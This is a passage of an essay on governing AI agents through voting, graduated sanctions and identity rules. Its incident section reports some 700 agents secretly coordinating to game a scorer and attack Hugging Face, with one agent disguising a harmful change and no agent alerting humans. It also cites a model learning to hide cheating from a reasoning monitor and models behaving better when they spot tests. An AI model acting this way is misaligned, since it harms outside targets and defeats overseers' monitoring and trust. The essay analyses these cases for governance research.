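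In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents voted for a leader instead of voting on rules. Four candidates each drafted a plan for a shared resource, and the other agents chose among them before every harvest. The instructions given to the candidates ranged from putting the group first to outdoing everyone else. The winner's plan guided the group but wasn't binding, because each agent still decided privately how much to take.

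Compared with groups that had no leader, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total and lasted 128.6 percent longer. Compared with groups under a fixed leader, the gains were 16.7 and 35.5 percent. But the average for fixed leaders includes bad ones. In the main runs with GPT-4o, groups harvested this much under different leaders:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) |
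|---|---|---|
| Fixed leader who values the group | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Elected leader | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Fixed leader who competes with the group | 101.2 | 1.1 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections. Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader, which is valuable when nobody knows a candidate's instructions in advance. Voters usually recognised the candidates who valued the group, and the competitive ones often got no votes. Elections helped much less when the candidates were poor. When GPT-4o agents were allowed to deceive and most candidates were selfish, groups that elected a leader harvested 121.9, barely more than the 117.5 harvested by groups without one.

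Groups with elected leaders also differ from leaderless groups in more than the vote. A leader sees how much each agent took and reports on it, although it may lie. In the eight-agent groups, half of the members were candidates, some of whom had instructions to restrain themselves for the sake of others. Leaderless groups had neither the reports nor the candidates. Gupta and colleagues isolate the effect of voting better because they add or remove the vote without changing the agents.

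Faulkner and colleagues' method is practical because voters only have to judge a few plans. It also lets the leader's private information reach the rest of the group. Voting on the norm itself makes the group less dependent on one agent's honesty, but every agent then needs to understand the lake well enough to tell a good limit from a bad one.

### Groups of copies in simple worlds

All four studies used small groups, which makes it difficult to say how voting would work in a large population:

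| Study | What agents voted on | What made the result effective | Agents per group | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niranjani and colleagues | Written amendments | Agents' own compliance | 6 | 10 |
| Rehm | Laws in code | Software | 5 | 5 per model |
| Gupta and colleagues | A written policy | Compliance and peer punishment | 10 | 10 |
| Faulkner and colleagues | A leader with a plan | Agents' own compliance | 8 or 20 | 10 |

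The largest groups in these experiments were Faulkner and colleagues' groups of 20 agents, which ran on GPT-4.1. Leaderless groups collapsed after one cycle, while those with elected leaders survived an average of 5.6 of 6 cycles, so voting can still help at that size. None of the experiments tried joining small local groups into a larger one, as the biggest irrigation systems Ostrom studied did.

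Five or ten runs can reveal a large effect but not a moderate one, especially when results depend on the model. The ballot experiments are much better at detecting moderate effects because they collected hundreds of votes on each version of a law. But each experiment used only one law, so another law might produce different figures.

All the agents in each group ran on the same model, so they may have agreed more because of shared training than because they reconciled different interests. The freight companies' agents would probably run on different models, each instructed to serve its own operator, so they might be slower to agree.

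The worlds were also simple. Agents could measure success in fish or tokens, and the researchers decided in advance what a law could change. The agents didn't have to define an "urgent" shipment or argue about whether a rule covered an unexpected case. They also couldn't change the voting threshold or who could vote, so the experiments tested collective choice within constitutional rules fixed by the researchers.

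Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had chosen a rule by vote with students who were given the same rule without a vote. None of the agent studies made this comparison, so the agents may have done better because they had a shared rule, whatever its source. Researchers could conveniently test this with Gupta and colleagues' lake by recording the policies one group adopts in each round and announcing them on the same schedule to a second group that never votes.

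## What is left of a sanction without shame, memory or a fixed identity?

None of the experiments described so far let an offender leave and return under a new name. Outside the laboratory, an operator can shut down an agent that has just received a warning and start another that has never seen it. Penalties can still work on such agents, but mostly by limiting what they can do and by imposing losses on their operators.

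Among people, a single fine can inform an offender, deter him, shame him and give him a way back to good standing. If he keeps offending, the next sanction may exclude him. Each of these effects requires something different of the offender.

### What each function requires

A penalty informs only if it reaches whoever acts next. A farmer remembers his fine at the next rotation. A language model works from the text it receives and any notes its software saves, so a new instance has no record of an old warning unless somebody includes it. This is easy to fix, and warnings can then work better than they do among people. The program in the market experiment repeated each firm's status every round, and a freight company could pass one agent's warning to all four of its agents at once.

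Deterrence requires an offender that adjusts to costs and stands to lose something it is trying to get. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents already meet this requirement, because they change their plans when they run into obstacles or expense. On this view, an agent that moves its work to the cloud because the local hardware is slow will also respond to a fine, whether or not it is conscious. The market experiment supports this view, at least for agents instructed to maximise profit. But the fine has to affect the agent's own goal. If a freight company tells its agent to find schedules as fast as possible and pays fines from a separate budget, a fine doesn't affect anything the agent is pursuing.

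A model that behaves better after a rebuke doesn't necessarily feel shame. Language models learn from text in which people apologise and try to please one another, so a model may apologise and then behave better without minding the rebuke. Still, social language can change what agents do. In Rehm's ballots, a note about duty to the community made agents much more willing to approve their own removal, and a note about self-interest made them less willing.

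Those ballots also show why a rebuke is a poor substitute for shame. A farmer can't easily stop feeling guilty, and guilt may restrain him when no guard is watching, but an operator can delete a rebuke from an agent's instructions or add a paragraph that outweighs it. An apology is also weak evidence of reform, because a language model can produce one so easily. The Japanese villages based fines partly on how readily the offender made amends. A service that copied them should count only amends it can check, such as an agent giving up some of the next day's allowance of requests.

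An agent can regain good standing only if records last and a good one benefits it. Software keeps records well, and a good record can be valuable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as a kind of capital that brings an agent more business. But an agent entrusted with more business can also take more in a single fraud. In the model, it stays honest only if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, outweighs what it could take now.

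A record also has to describe the agent that is acting now. If a company switches its agent to another model, the account still shows six months of good behaviour by the old model.

Exclusion requires nothing of the agent's mind, since the service simply stops answering. It only has to recognise the agent if it comes back.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can weaken a norm that people were already following. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents arrived more than ten minutes late, then removed it at the start of week 17.

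| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and now they saw it as a service they could buy. The other, which doesn't depend on kindness or guilt, is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were often late. Their contract didn't say, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place, until the fine led them to think 10 shekels was the worst that could happen.

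An agent that maximises a score treats a fine as a price from the start, if the fine lowers that score. Dell'Anna and colleagues' supervising program relied on this when it adjusted fines to reach a target number of violations. Such an agent has no guilt for a fine to displace. But many language-model agents are also trained to follow instructions, and some might keep to a limit of 50 requests, with no fine attached, because it is the rule. Charging them one credit per breach could lead them to treat exceeding the limit as a permitted option.

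Existing experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. The written ban on collusion had no reliable effect in the market experiment, so those agents had little restraint to lose. Teo found no consistent difference between calling a penalty a "fee" and calling it a "punishment". A closer test would copy the day-care study by giving agents a rule without a penalty, adding a small fine and then removing it.

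The explanation based on information applies to agents more directly. If a service publishes its ladder of penalties, an agent can know exactly what the penalty for each offence will be. The parents' fine was the same for the twentieth late arrival as for the first, whereas a ladder makes the penalty for the twentieth much heavier. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. A service should therefore publish its heaviest penalty along with its lightest, and make the heaviest larger than the gain from offending. This won't help if offenders can leave before they reach the heaviest penalty.

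### Who receives the penalty?

A penalty on "the agent" can fall on at least four different things:

| Target | What a penalty can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Stop one running copy | Other copies carry on, and any memory of the penalty may end with that copy |
| Model | Ban or retrain every copy | Operators who did nothing wrong lose a tool or get a changed one |
| Account | Restrict access and keep a record | The operator opens another account |
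| Operator | Take money, end a contract or lead to a lawsuit | The operator may be unable to predict what the agent does |

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the choice with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one still won't deter them, because the other can carry on for both. Deterring them requires punishing both.

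One company's four freight agents may resemble this second pair. If the service suspends one, the other three can take over its most urgent work. Two companies' agents may run on the same model but pursue different aims, because their operators give them different instructions. It would therefore make more sense here to group agents by operator than by model.

The groups can also grow without anyone noticing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a corporation has to register a new subsidiary, while an AI agent can create more agents without any registration or record of the legal authority under which each acts. Suspending the first agent may leave the others running.

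### The price of a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to another group and started again. Economists use the term whitewashing for dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

Suppose a system of graduated sanctions sets penalties of 1, 5 and 40 for the first three detected offences, and 40 for every later one. A new identity costs 3, and an operator can abandon the old one before paying. After the first detection, the operator pays the penalty of 1 because a new identity would cost more. After the second, it buys a new identity for 3 instead of paying 5, and its next penalty is 1 again. A rational violator therefore never pays more than 3 for a detection and pays 2 on average, so the penalty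 of 40 does not deter it.

If each offence gains 10 and monitors catch one in four, the penalty per detection has to average about 40 to cancel the gain. The service could try to restore that penalty by charging for new identities. An entry fee of 40 isn't enough, because each new identity also brings two more low penalties. A violator would pay 1 for the first detection, 5 for the second and 40 for a new identity at the third, an average of about 15 per detection. The fee has to reach 114 before starting again is no cheaper than staying and paying 40 each time, since (1 + 5 + 114) / 3 = 40.

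| Arrangement | Violator's lowest average cost per detection | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| New identity for 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Entry fee of 40 | about 15 | 40 |
| Entry fee of 114 | 40 | 114 |
| New identity for 3, then 56 days of probation that cost 2 a day | 40 | 115, mostly in lost use |
| Identifier the operator can't replace | close to 40 in the long run | Proof of identity |

An honest freight company with four new agents would pay 456 in entry fees, at 114 each, before it got any answers. The fee also affects rich and poor operators differently. Friedman and Resnick show that a fee can keep out people with little money and still fail to deter the wealthiest from misbehaving.

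A refundable deposit seems fairer, because an honest operator gets it back. It lets the service collect a penalty before the offender leaves, but the offender can still shed its record. In the example, a violator could lose 1 from the deposit, withdraw the rest and buy a new identity for 3, so each detection would cost only 4. The service could hold the deposit for months after an agent leaves, or keep all of it after a serious offence. Gatta and colleagues note that larger stakes can discourage fraud but also make honest work more expensive.

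Probation requires no large payment and limits the damage a new agent can do. On the schedule service, a newcomer might have half the normal allowance for its first eight weeks. Friedman and Resnick found similar customs online, where newcomers trading playing cards had to send theirs first and trust the established trader to reciprocate. They call this "paying your dues". Probation gives agents a reason to keep an established name, but it burdens newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

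Friedman and Resnick also proved that this loss is hard to avoid. In their model, many players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and new players replace a fixed share of them after each round. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a new name is free. If everyone always cooperated, each player would earn 1 point a round. If established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers, players have a reason to keep their names, but the average falls to about 0.95 when a tenth of players leave each round and to 0.89 when a fifth leave. In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable pattern of behaviour does much better, because nobody can distinguish a true newcomer from a returning offender.

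Rapid turnover is normal for AI agents. If a company replaces its instances every morning and each new one must serve eight weeks of probation, none will finish. Applying probation to the operator is more practical, because new agents can then inherit the operator's standing.

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one per community, such as a group of support forums. Encryption lets the intermediary certify the identifier without learning which one the person received, like signing a letter through carbon paper in a sealed envelope. Members can then distrust anyone without a certified identifier and treat certified newcomers well. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues or entry fees.

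This solution depends on being able to count people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that methods for proving that someone is a unique person don't transfer to AI agents, because anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. Giving each copy a permanent identifier would only produce more identifiers. Giving one to each operator would work better, though a corporate group might still obtain several through different companies. The privacy protection also limits the community's options, because if nobody can connect an identifier to its owner, the community can exclude that owner but can't sue.

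Names and reputations are already cheap in public agent registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains under a shared standard, ERC-8004. On Ethereum, nearly half of the agents came from bulk registrations, the largest of which created 182 at once. Depending on the blockchain, between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents or less. These figures suggest that the price would deter few offenders from coming back under new names, though they don't measure how many did.

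*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding each agent to a human principal, so that other agents can see which agents share a principal. A service could then disregard praise that a principal's agents give one another, and a suspended principal couldn't return simply by renaming an agent.

### A ladder for agents that forget

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes graduated sanctions designed for agents that may not remember being punished. The agents write and review entries in a shared knowledge base. Violations lead first to warnings, then to limits on how often an agent may act, then to suspended privileges, and eventually to a ban. Serious offences, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more than poor content, so the sanction depends on both severity and repetition.

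Johnson expects deterrence to work on agents that keep a memory and on operators who pay attention. Where deterrence fails, the penalties can still contain the damage. A limit on activity slows the damage even if the agent never learns why it was limited, and a suspension prevents the agent from using the suspended privileges. Agents and operators can look up their current status at any time, which partly makes up for missing memory. At the higher levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and restart it.

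The protocol treats broken agents separately from attackers. Random mistakes, such as badly formatted or duplicate entries, suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest an attack. The protocol quarantines an agent that seems faulty by reducing its voting weight and moving its entries to a low-priority queue, but it doesn't count the errors towards heavier penalties. An attacker might pretend to be faulty to get this gentler treatment. Johnson limits the time in quarantine, after which an unrepaired agent faces the ordinary sanctions.

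Nobody yet knows how well this ladder works. Johnson simulated 100 agents with seven patterns of behaviour and compared the full protocol with a majority vote. In the harder of two scenarios, 80.7 percent of the entries accepted under the protocol were good, compared with 74.0 percent under a majority vote. But the simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so they can't explain the improvement. The most useful single component was keeping votes hidden until everyone had voted.

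### Making the operator answer for the agent

Törnberg argues that identifiable people or organisations must be held accountable, because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. Records should show what each agent did and which model it ran on. Törnberg's MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents, holds persistent operators accountable and publishes a log of activities and decisions. Törnberg also proposes a wider publishing scheme in which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so an operator gains no credit by starting another agent. Törnberg reports no results on whether the journal improves conduct.

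An operator can make up for much of what an agent lacks, because it remembers earlier penalties, usually has money to lose and can change the agent's instructions. The freight companies could keep two records. One would track each agent's breaches and lead to notices and cuts in its allowance. The other would count serious or repeated breaches by all of an operator's agents, including those it has shut down. If one agent was faulty, the operator's other agents would still get lenient first penalties, and the operator couldn't clear its own record by replacing an agent.

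California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy organisation. Operators of AI agents can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

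Arbel and colleagues agree that every AI action should be traceable to a person, but think this won't be enough. An operator may be bankrupt or out of a court's reach. Even a careful operator can't predict every decision an agent makes, and watching them all would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They give the example of a shop employee who commits murder. It may be right to hold the employer liable too, but a legal system that could punish only the employer would be incomplete.

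They propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It would hold the money and computing capacity the agents need for their goals, so a court could hinder those goals by taking some of these resources away. Agents in control would also have a reason to share access only with agents they trusted. This could help where operators can't control their agents closely, but only if the agents plan far enough ahead to protect the company's assets. The freight companies need it less because they know one another and can write penalties into a contract.

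### Retraining as a sanction

A critic might say that all this copies human punishment when developers have a better option, which is to retrain the model. Retraining can alter a model more thoroughly than a fine can alter a person, and the change can reach every copy without depending on shame or memory of an offence.

Some evidence supports this view. The agents that Ye and Steinhardt trained on bad advice and insecure code also behaved worse in unrelated competitions. If a small amount of training can spread bad conduct so widely, it may also spread good conduct. Arbel and colleagues also note that training builds responses to rewards into the model itself.

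A sanction can teach too narrow a lesson. A puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room may learn only that the living room is off limits, and urinate in the bedroom instead. Similarly, a model retrained to stay within one service's limit might still flood another service with requests.

Retraining can also teach a model to conceal misbehaviour, much as people can learn to hide from a guard. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the plan in its reasoning. The experiment penalised visible signs of cheating, so it doesn't show that all retraining has this effect. But after retraining, a developer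 should test the model with checks that weren't used in the training, because the original monitor may no longer detect cheating.

The freight companies usually couldn't order retraining anyway. The model's developer controls it, and a change made because of one operator's agent could affect thousands of others. The companies could ask an operator to repair its agent or switch to another model, but they would then have to decide what to do with the old record. If a repair erased it immediately, claiming to have retrained an agent would become another way to whitewash its record, but operators would have less reason to pay for repairs if the record never expired. The companies could let the repaired agent return with a reduced allowance and clear its record after several weeks of good conduct.

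## Who should have a say when agents' norms change?

People affected by what agents do should have the final say on agents' norms, even if they never use the agents. Agents can usefully propose changes, because they may be the first to notice that a rule isn't working. But if each agent had a vote, whoever ran the most copies would control the outcome.

### Members and outsiders

With AI agents, the parties that follow a rule, vote on it and suffer from it can all be different. On the freight companies' schedule service, a rule change could affect at least four groups:

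| Party | Example | What a rule change can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The twenty programs that send requests | Stop them from finishing a task, or suspend them |
| Operators | The five companies | Raise their costs or win them business |
| Other users | A small importer that pays for occasional access | Leave it with slower answers |
| Outsiders | Customers waiting for freight | Delay their goods or hide information from them |

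Suppose customers start switching to whichever company warns them first about a late ship. The five companies then agree that every agent must wait two hours before reporting a delay. Membership is clear, all five companies voted, their auditor answers to them, and penalties rise from a notice to suspension. The arrangement follows Ostrom's principles closely, but it is a cartel, and stronger enforcement leaves customers worse off.

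Ostrom's analysis excluded any group able to form a cartel large enough to affect prices. Her principles help explain how a group keeps an agreement, but they aren't a test of whether the agreement is good for anyone else. One could read "those affected" in her third principle to include a cartel's customers, but it gives no method for finding them or deciding how much weight their votes should have.

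### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

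The main message board began when an agent asked others for ideas about an ExploitGym task that was impossible to complete in the way the instructions required. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks have this problem. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Many soon began working together to trick the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

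The agents quickly divided up the work. One took over the first agent's notes and became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments when it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. An "owner" was in charge of a file or tool, "HOLD" meant others should leave it alone, and "VETO" blocked a proposed action. In one team, only the owner was supposed to replace a certain file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, a teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The system worked less well when another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

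Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, the problem that led theorists to doubt that people could govern a commons. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were willing to help.

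Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But doubts rarely changed what agents did. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. One reasoned that although the attack was out of scope, its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. No agent alerted a human, and some treated the message board as the proper authority.

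The incident shows that agents can cooperate well for a bad purpose. Törnberg uses it to distinguish collective capability (what a group of agents can accomplish) from collective alignment (whether the group keeps to the aims and limits people have set). The agents' veto spared one researcher an unwanted email. But nobody on the board represented Hugging Face or its users, and better coordination made the attack more damaging to them.

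The incident doesn't show that agents would abuse a legitimate right to help revise their norms. OpenAI hadn't authorised them to communicate, let alone make rules. The group had no fixed membership or agreed voting threshold, and the conventions Wijk and colleagues describe carried no graduated penalties. A fair test would give agents a recognised way to propose changes, with people watching and outsiders represented. This was also a single incident, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model.

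### Do the reasons for participation apply to agents?

Letting people help change the rules that bind them draws on their local knowledge, improves compliance and respects their entitlement to a say. Some of these reasons apply to AI agents much more strongly than others do.

Of the reasons to give agents a say, local knowledge applies best. The ExploitGym agents often worked out that their tasks were impossible, which was useful information for anyone running the test. They also noticed problems with their own arrangements. When the main message list became too crowded, two agents separately invented personal inboxes, and others copied the idea. If there had been an official way to report a broken task, some agents might have used it instead of cheating. But this is uncertain, because the few that considered alerting people and saw no way to do so didn't look for one.

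Agents can also be confidently wrong. The ExploitGym agents believed that the scoring program would read their records to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a safeguard that didn't exist. An agent's report that a rule is failing is a good reason to investigate, but people should check the report before they change the rule, and they can do so without giving the agent a vote.

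The argument that agents would comply better if they had a say is weaker. The ExploitGym agents often respected their own holds and vetoes while ignoring the limits in their instructions, which might suggest that they prefer rules they helped make. But their own rules helped them reach their goal, while the official limits hindered them. Agents that arrived later also adopted conventions they had not helped create. Nobody has yet run Dal Bó and colleagues' voting experiment with agents. Even if agents did comply better with rules they had chosen, the benefit might not extend to a new instance that never voted.

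Entitlement is the most disputed reason for giving agents a say. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems might realistically soon have interests that count morally, either because they are conscious or because they can set and pursue their own goals in a sufficiently rich sense. The paper considers this likely enough for companies to start preparing, though not certain. If it is right, a rule that confines or deletes an agent could wrong that agent.

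Others think this takes the appearance of a mind too seriously. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in 2025 that there was no evidence existing models were conscious, and that developers should avoid building models that seem conscious. An agent's own statements can't settle the matter. One ExploitGym agent considered whether its "own utility" was already close to zero before it agreed to end its run for the others. It may have had something to lose, or it may only have produced the kind of reasoning people write when they have something to lose.

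A being can have interests that count without being entitled to vote, as young children do. Adults protect children's interests, and a guardian could similarly speak for an agent when a rule might harm it. The guardian shouldn't work for the agent's operator, which may profit from the treatment in question. For now, the customers have a much clearer claim to a say, because nobody doubts that hiding a delay from them can harm them.

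### Why one agent, one vote fails

Suppose each of the freight companies' twenty agents has a vote and a change needs 80 percent of the votes. If one company's four agents oppose a change that everyone else supports, the change passes by 16 votes to 4, which is exactly 80 percent. If that company starts one more copy of an agent, the vote is 16 to 5, or about 76 percent, so the company now has a veto. With 60 extra copies, it would have 64 of 80 votes and could pass any rule alone.

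The other companies could respond by starting copies too. They would all pay for agents whose only job was to vote, and the company with the most computing power would win.

Even without deliberate cheating, a large majority means little when it consists of copies of one model. If the 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face had voted on it, about 665 of the votes would have come from instances of the same model, which shared training and, in many cases, the same mistaken belief about the scoring program.

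This problem remains even if AI systems have interests that matter morally. Each copy might then deserve consideration, but the company that decided how many copies to create would still control the election.

### Dividing authority between agents and people

The main alternatives limit the power of copies in different ways:

| Arrangement | What an operator gains by adding copies | Who may still have no say |
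|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | More votes | Outsiders |
| One vote per operator | Nothing | Outsiders |
| Agents propose and people ratify | More proposals | Anyone not represented among the people who ratify |
| People set aims and agents settle details | More influence over the details | Anyone left out when people set the aims |

Voting by operator suits the freight companies' everyday decisions because the companies know one another, pay for the service, and can't gain votes by adding agents. They would still have to stop a company from gaining votes through subsidiaries and decide whether large companies should have more votes than small ones.

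This does nothing about the two-hour delay, which all five companies support. The customers need some power too. The companies could require the consent of a customers' representative for any rule about what agents tell customers, and still set the request limit themselves. That requirement belongs in the constitutional rules, where four companies can't remove it by an ordinary vote.

If agents propose changes and people ratify them, the service can use what agents know without giving them control. An agent might suggest the higher night limit, for example, and the companies could check the logs before voting. Copies of an agent could still submit more proposals than people can review. The agents on the ExploitGym message board sent about 14,000 messages and files a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 29 people working eight hours a day. The companies could limit each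 operator to a few open proposals at a time and combine duplicates.

Törnberg favours a broader division, in which people decide what a group of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and agents decide how to do the work. In science, for example, institutions run by people could choose and fund research goals. Agents could then develop competing hypotheses and earn rewards for independently confirmed progress. Törnberg warns that such rewards could lead agents to pursue whatever is easiest to measure. The idea also remains untested, because Törnberg's own journal for AI agents implements five other principles.

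On the schedule service, people could set the total capacity at 1,000 requests a minute and let agents adjust the individual limit, as long as their combined limits stayed within that total. If ten agents were running at three in the morning, each could make 100 requests a minute. People should decide what counts as "urgent", because that definition determines whose freight waits. The hard part is deciding which details are harmless enough to delegate.

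Stating an aim isn't enough to make agents keep to it. The ExploitGym agents had instructions on what to achieve and which method to use, but many looked for ways around the restriction on method. People who leave the details to agents therefore also need to enforce the limits in a way that doesn't depend on the agents' agreement.

### Can the human decision-makers be trusted?

People who ratify rules for agents may be too slow, serve the wrong interests or fail to represent those affected. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) acknowledge that agents act much faster than people can review what they do. But they object to the usual remedy of adding more programs to supervise the agents, because each new layer leaves less room for human judgement. They want people to define and record agents' objectives, and to lead the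 audits.

They don't explain in detail how human auditors would keep up. Part of the answer is that changing a rule is less urgent than enforcing one. The agents' attack on Hugging Face grew from a few participants to hundreds within hours, so a committee that met weekly couldn't have stopped it. An automatic suspension under the existing rules might have. The same committee would be quick enough to decide whether the night limit should be 80 or 100.

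The decision-makers may also favour the companies that appoint them. Törnberg recommends recording each decision and the reasons for it, and allowing independent appeals, but accepts that an appeals body can share the decision-makers' bias. Paying the customers' representative from a fund that no single company controls would also help.

Agents can also influence the decision if people rely on them for summaries. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, although instances of that model had taken part in it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's software as routine, and the deception wasn't clear from the summary. A second analysis agent suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents on the message board had approved it. A committee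 reading such summaries could approve a bad rule even if no one had bribed or threatened its members. Its members should therefore read some of the original records and hear directly from people who oppose a change.

To make decisions more representative, Almeida and colleagues favor many local experiments with direct public participation over large councils of interest groups. They cite an Australian government platform where public servants test AI tools under controlled conditions. Public servants know whether a tool helps them do their jobs, but people who apply for benefits or permits may have different complaints. For the freight service, customers could elect their representative, or the companies could select a panel of customers at random.

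None of these remedies is complete, but replacing people with agents wouldn't prevent capture. Operators write their agents' instructions, so an agent's vote starts out under its operator's influence. Customers can at least demand reasons from a human representative and choose someone else next time.

### Who revises the norms now?

In practice, the companies that develop the models write the most widely used norms. OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It added guidance on context and oversight and removed much of the detailed advice on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations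 their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This resembles Törnberg's division between aims that humans set and details they delegate.

OpenAI, developers and users have unequal power to make these changes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers can direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users can direct the model's work within the limits that remain. In Ostrom's terms, developers and users can make some operational rules, but OpenAI decides how far those rules can go. Under the value of care, models should consider the circumstances of the people their actions affect. That might protect outsiders like Hugging Face, but it gives them no part in writing the rules.

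In the 2025 Model Spec, copied in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI invites people to discuss improvements publicly and promises to update the document in response to feedback. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted AI that more people could "help shape". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that, for an earlier version, more than 1,000 users gave feedback in a pilot study, as part of testing how well models followed the document. OpenAI has also put the text in the public domain, so anyone can adapt it for another model.

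These channels can bring in local knowledge, but they fall short of Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, because OpenAI can hear every objection and still decide alone. Garrido-Merchán regards this principle as the one that most clearly separates a commons from a firm, where the owners set the rules. By that test, the Model Spec is a set of firm rules, even though it has a comment period. The October revision may not have changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples were too easy to guide a model through hard cases.

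Anthropic has experimented with input from both the public and its models. In 2023, it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company wrote that it asks current models for feedback on the document. Such feedback could reveal unclear or contradictory rules, but a model's approval is weaker evidence that a rule is fair, because the company that wants the approval also trained the model.

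## Can a norm be relaxed by the same procedure that tightened it?

The same people can decide whether to tighten or relax a norm, but they should ask for different evidence in each case. A serious incident can justify tightening a norm at once, while a long period without incidents is much weaker grounds for relaxing it, because the norm itself may have prevented them.

Suppose the agents on the schedule service keep to 50 requests a minute for a month and nobody has to wait. The companies have learned that a limit of 50 works, but very little about a limit of 100, which nobody has tried. The logs that showed half the capacity idle at night were better evidence for a higher night limit, because they measured the spare capacity that extra requests would use.

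Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it was being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in a scenario designed to tempt it. Agents seldom say that they have recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign that it had recognised the test.

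### The cost of never relaxing

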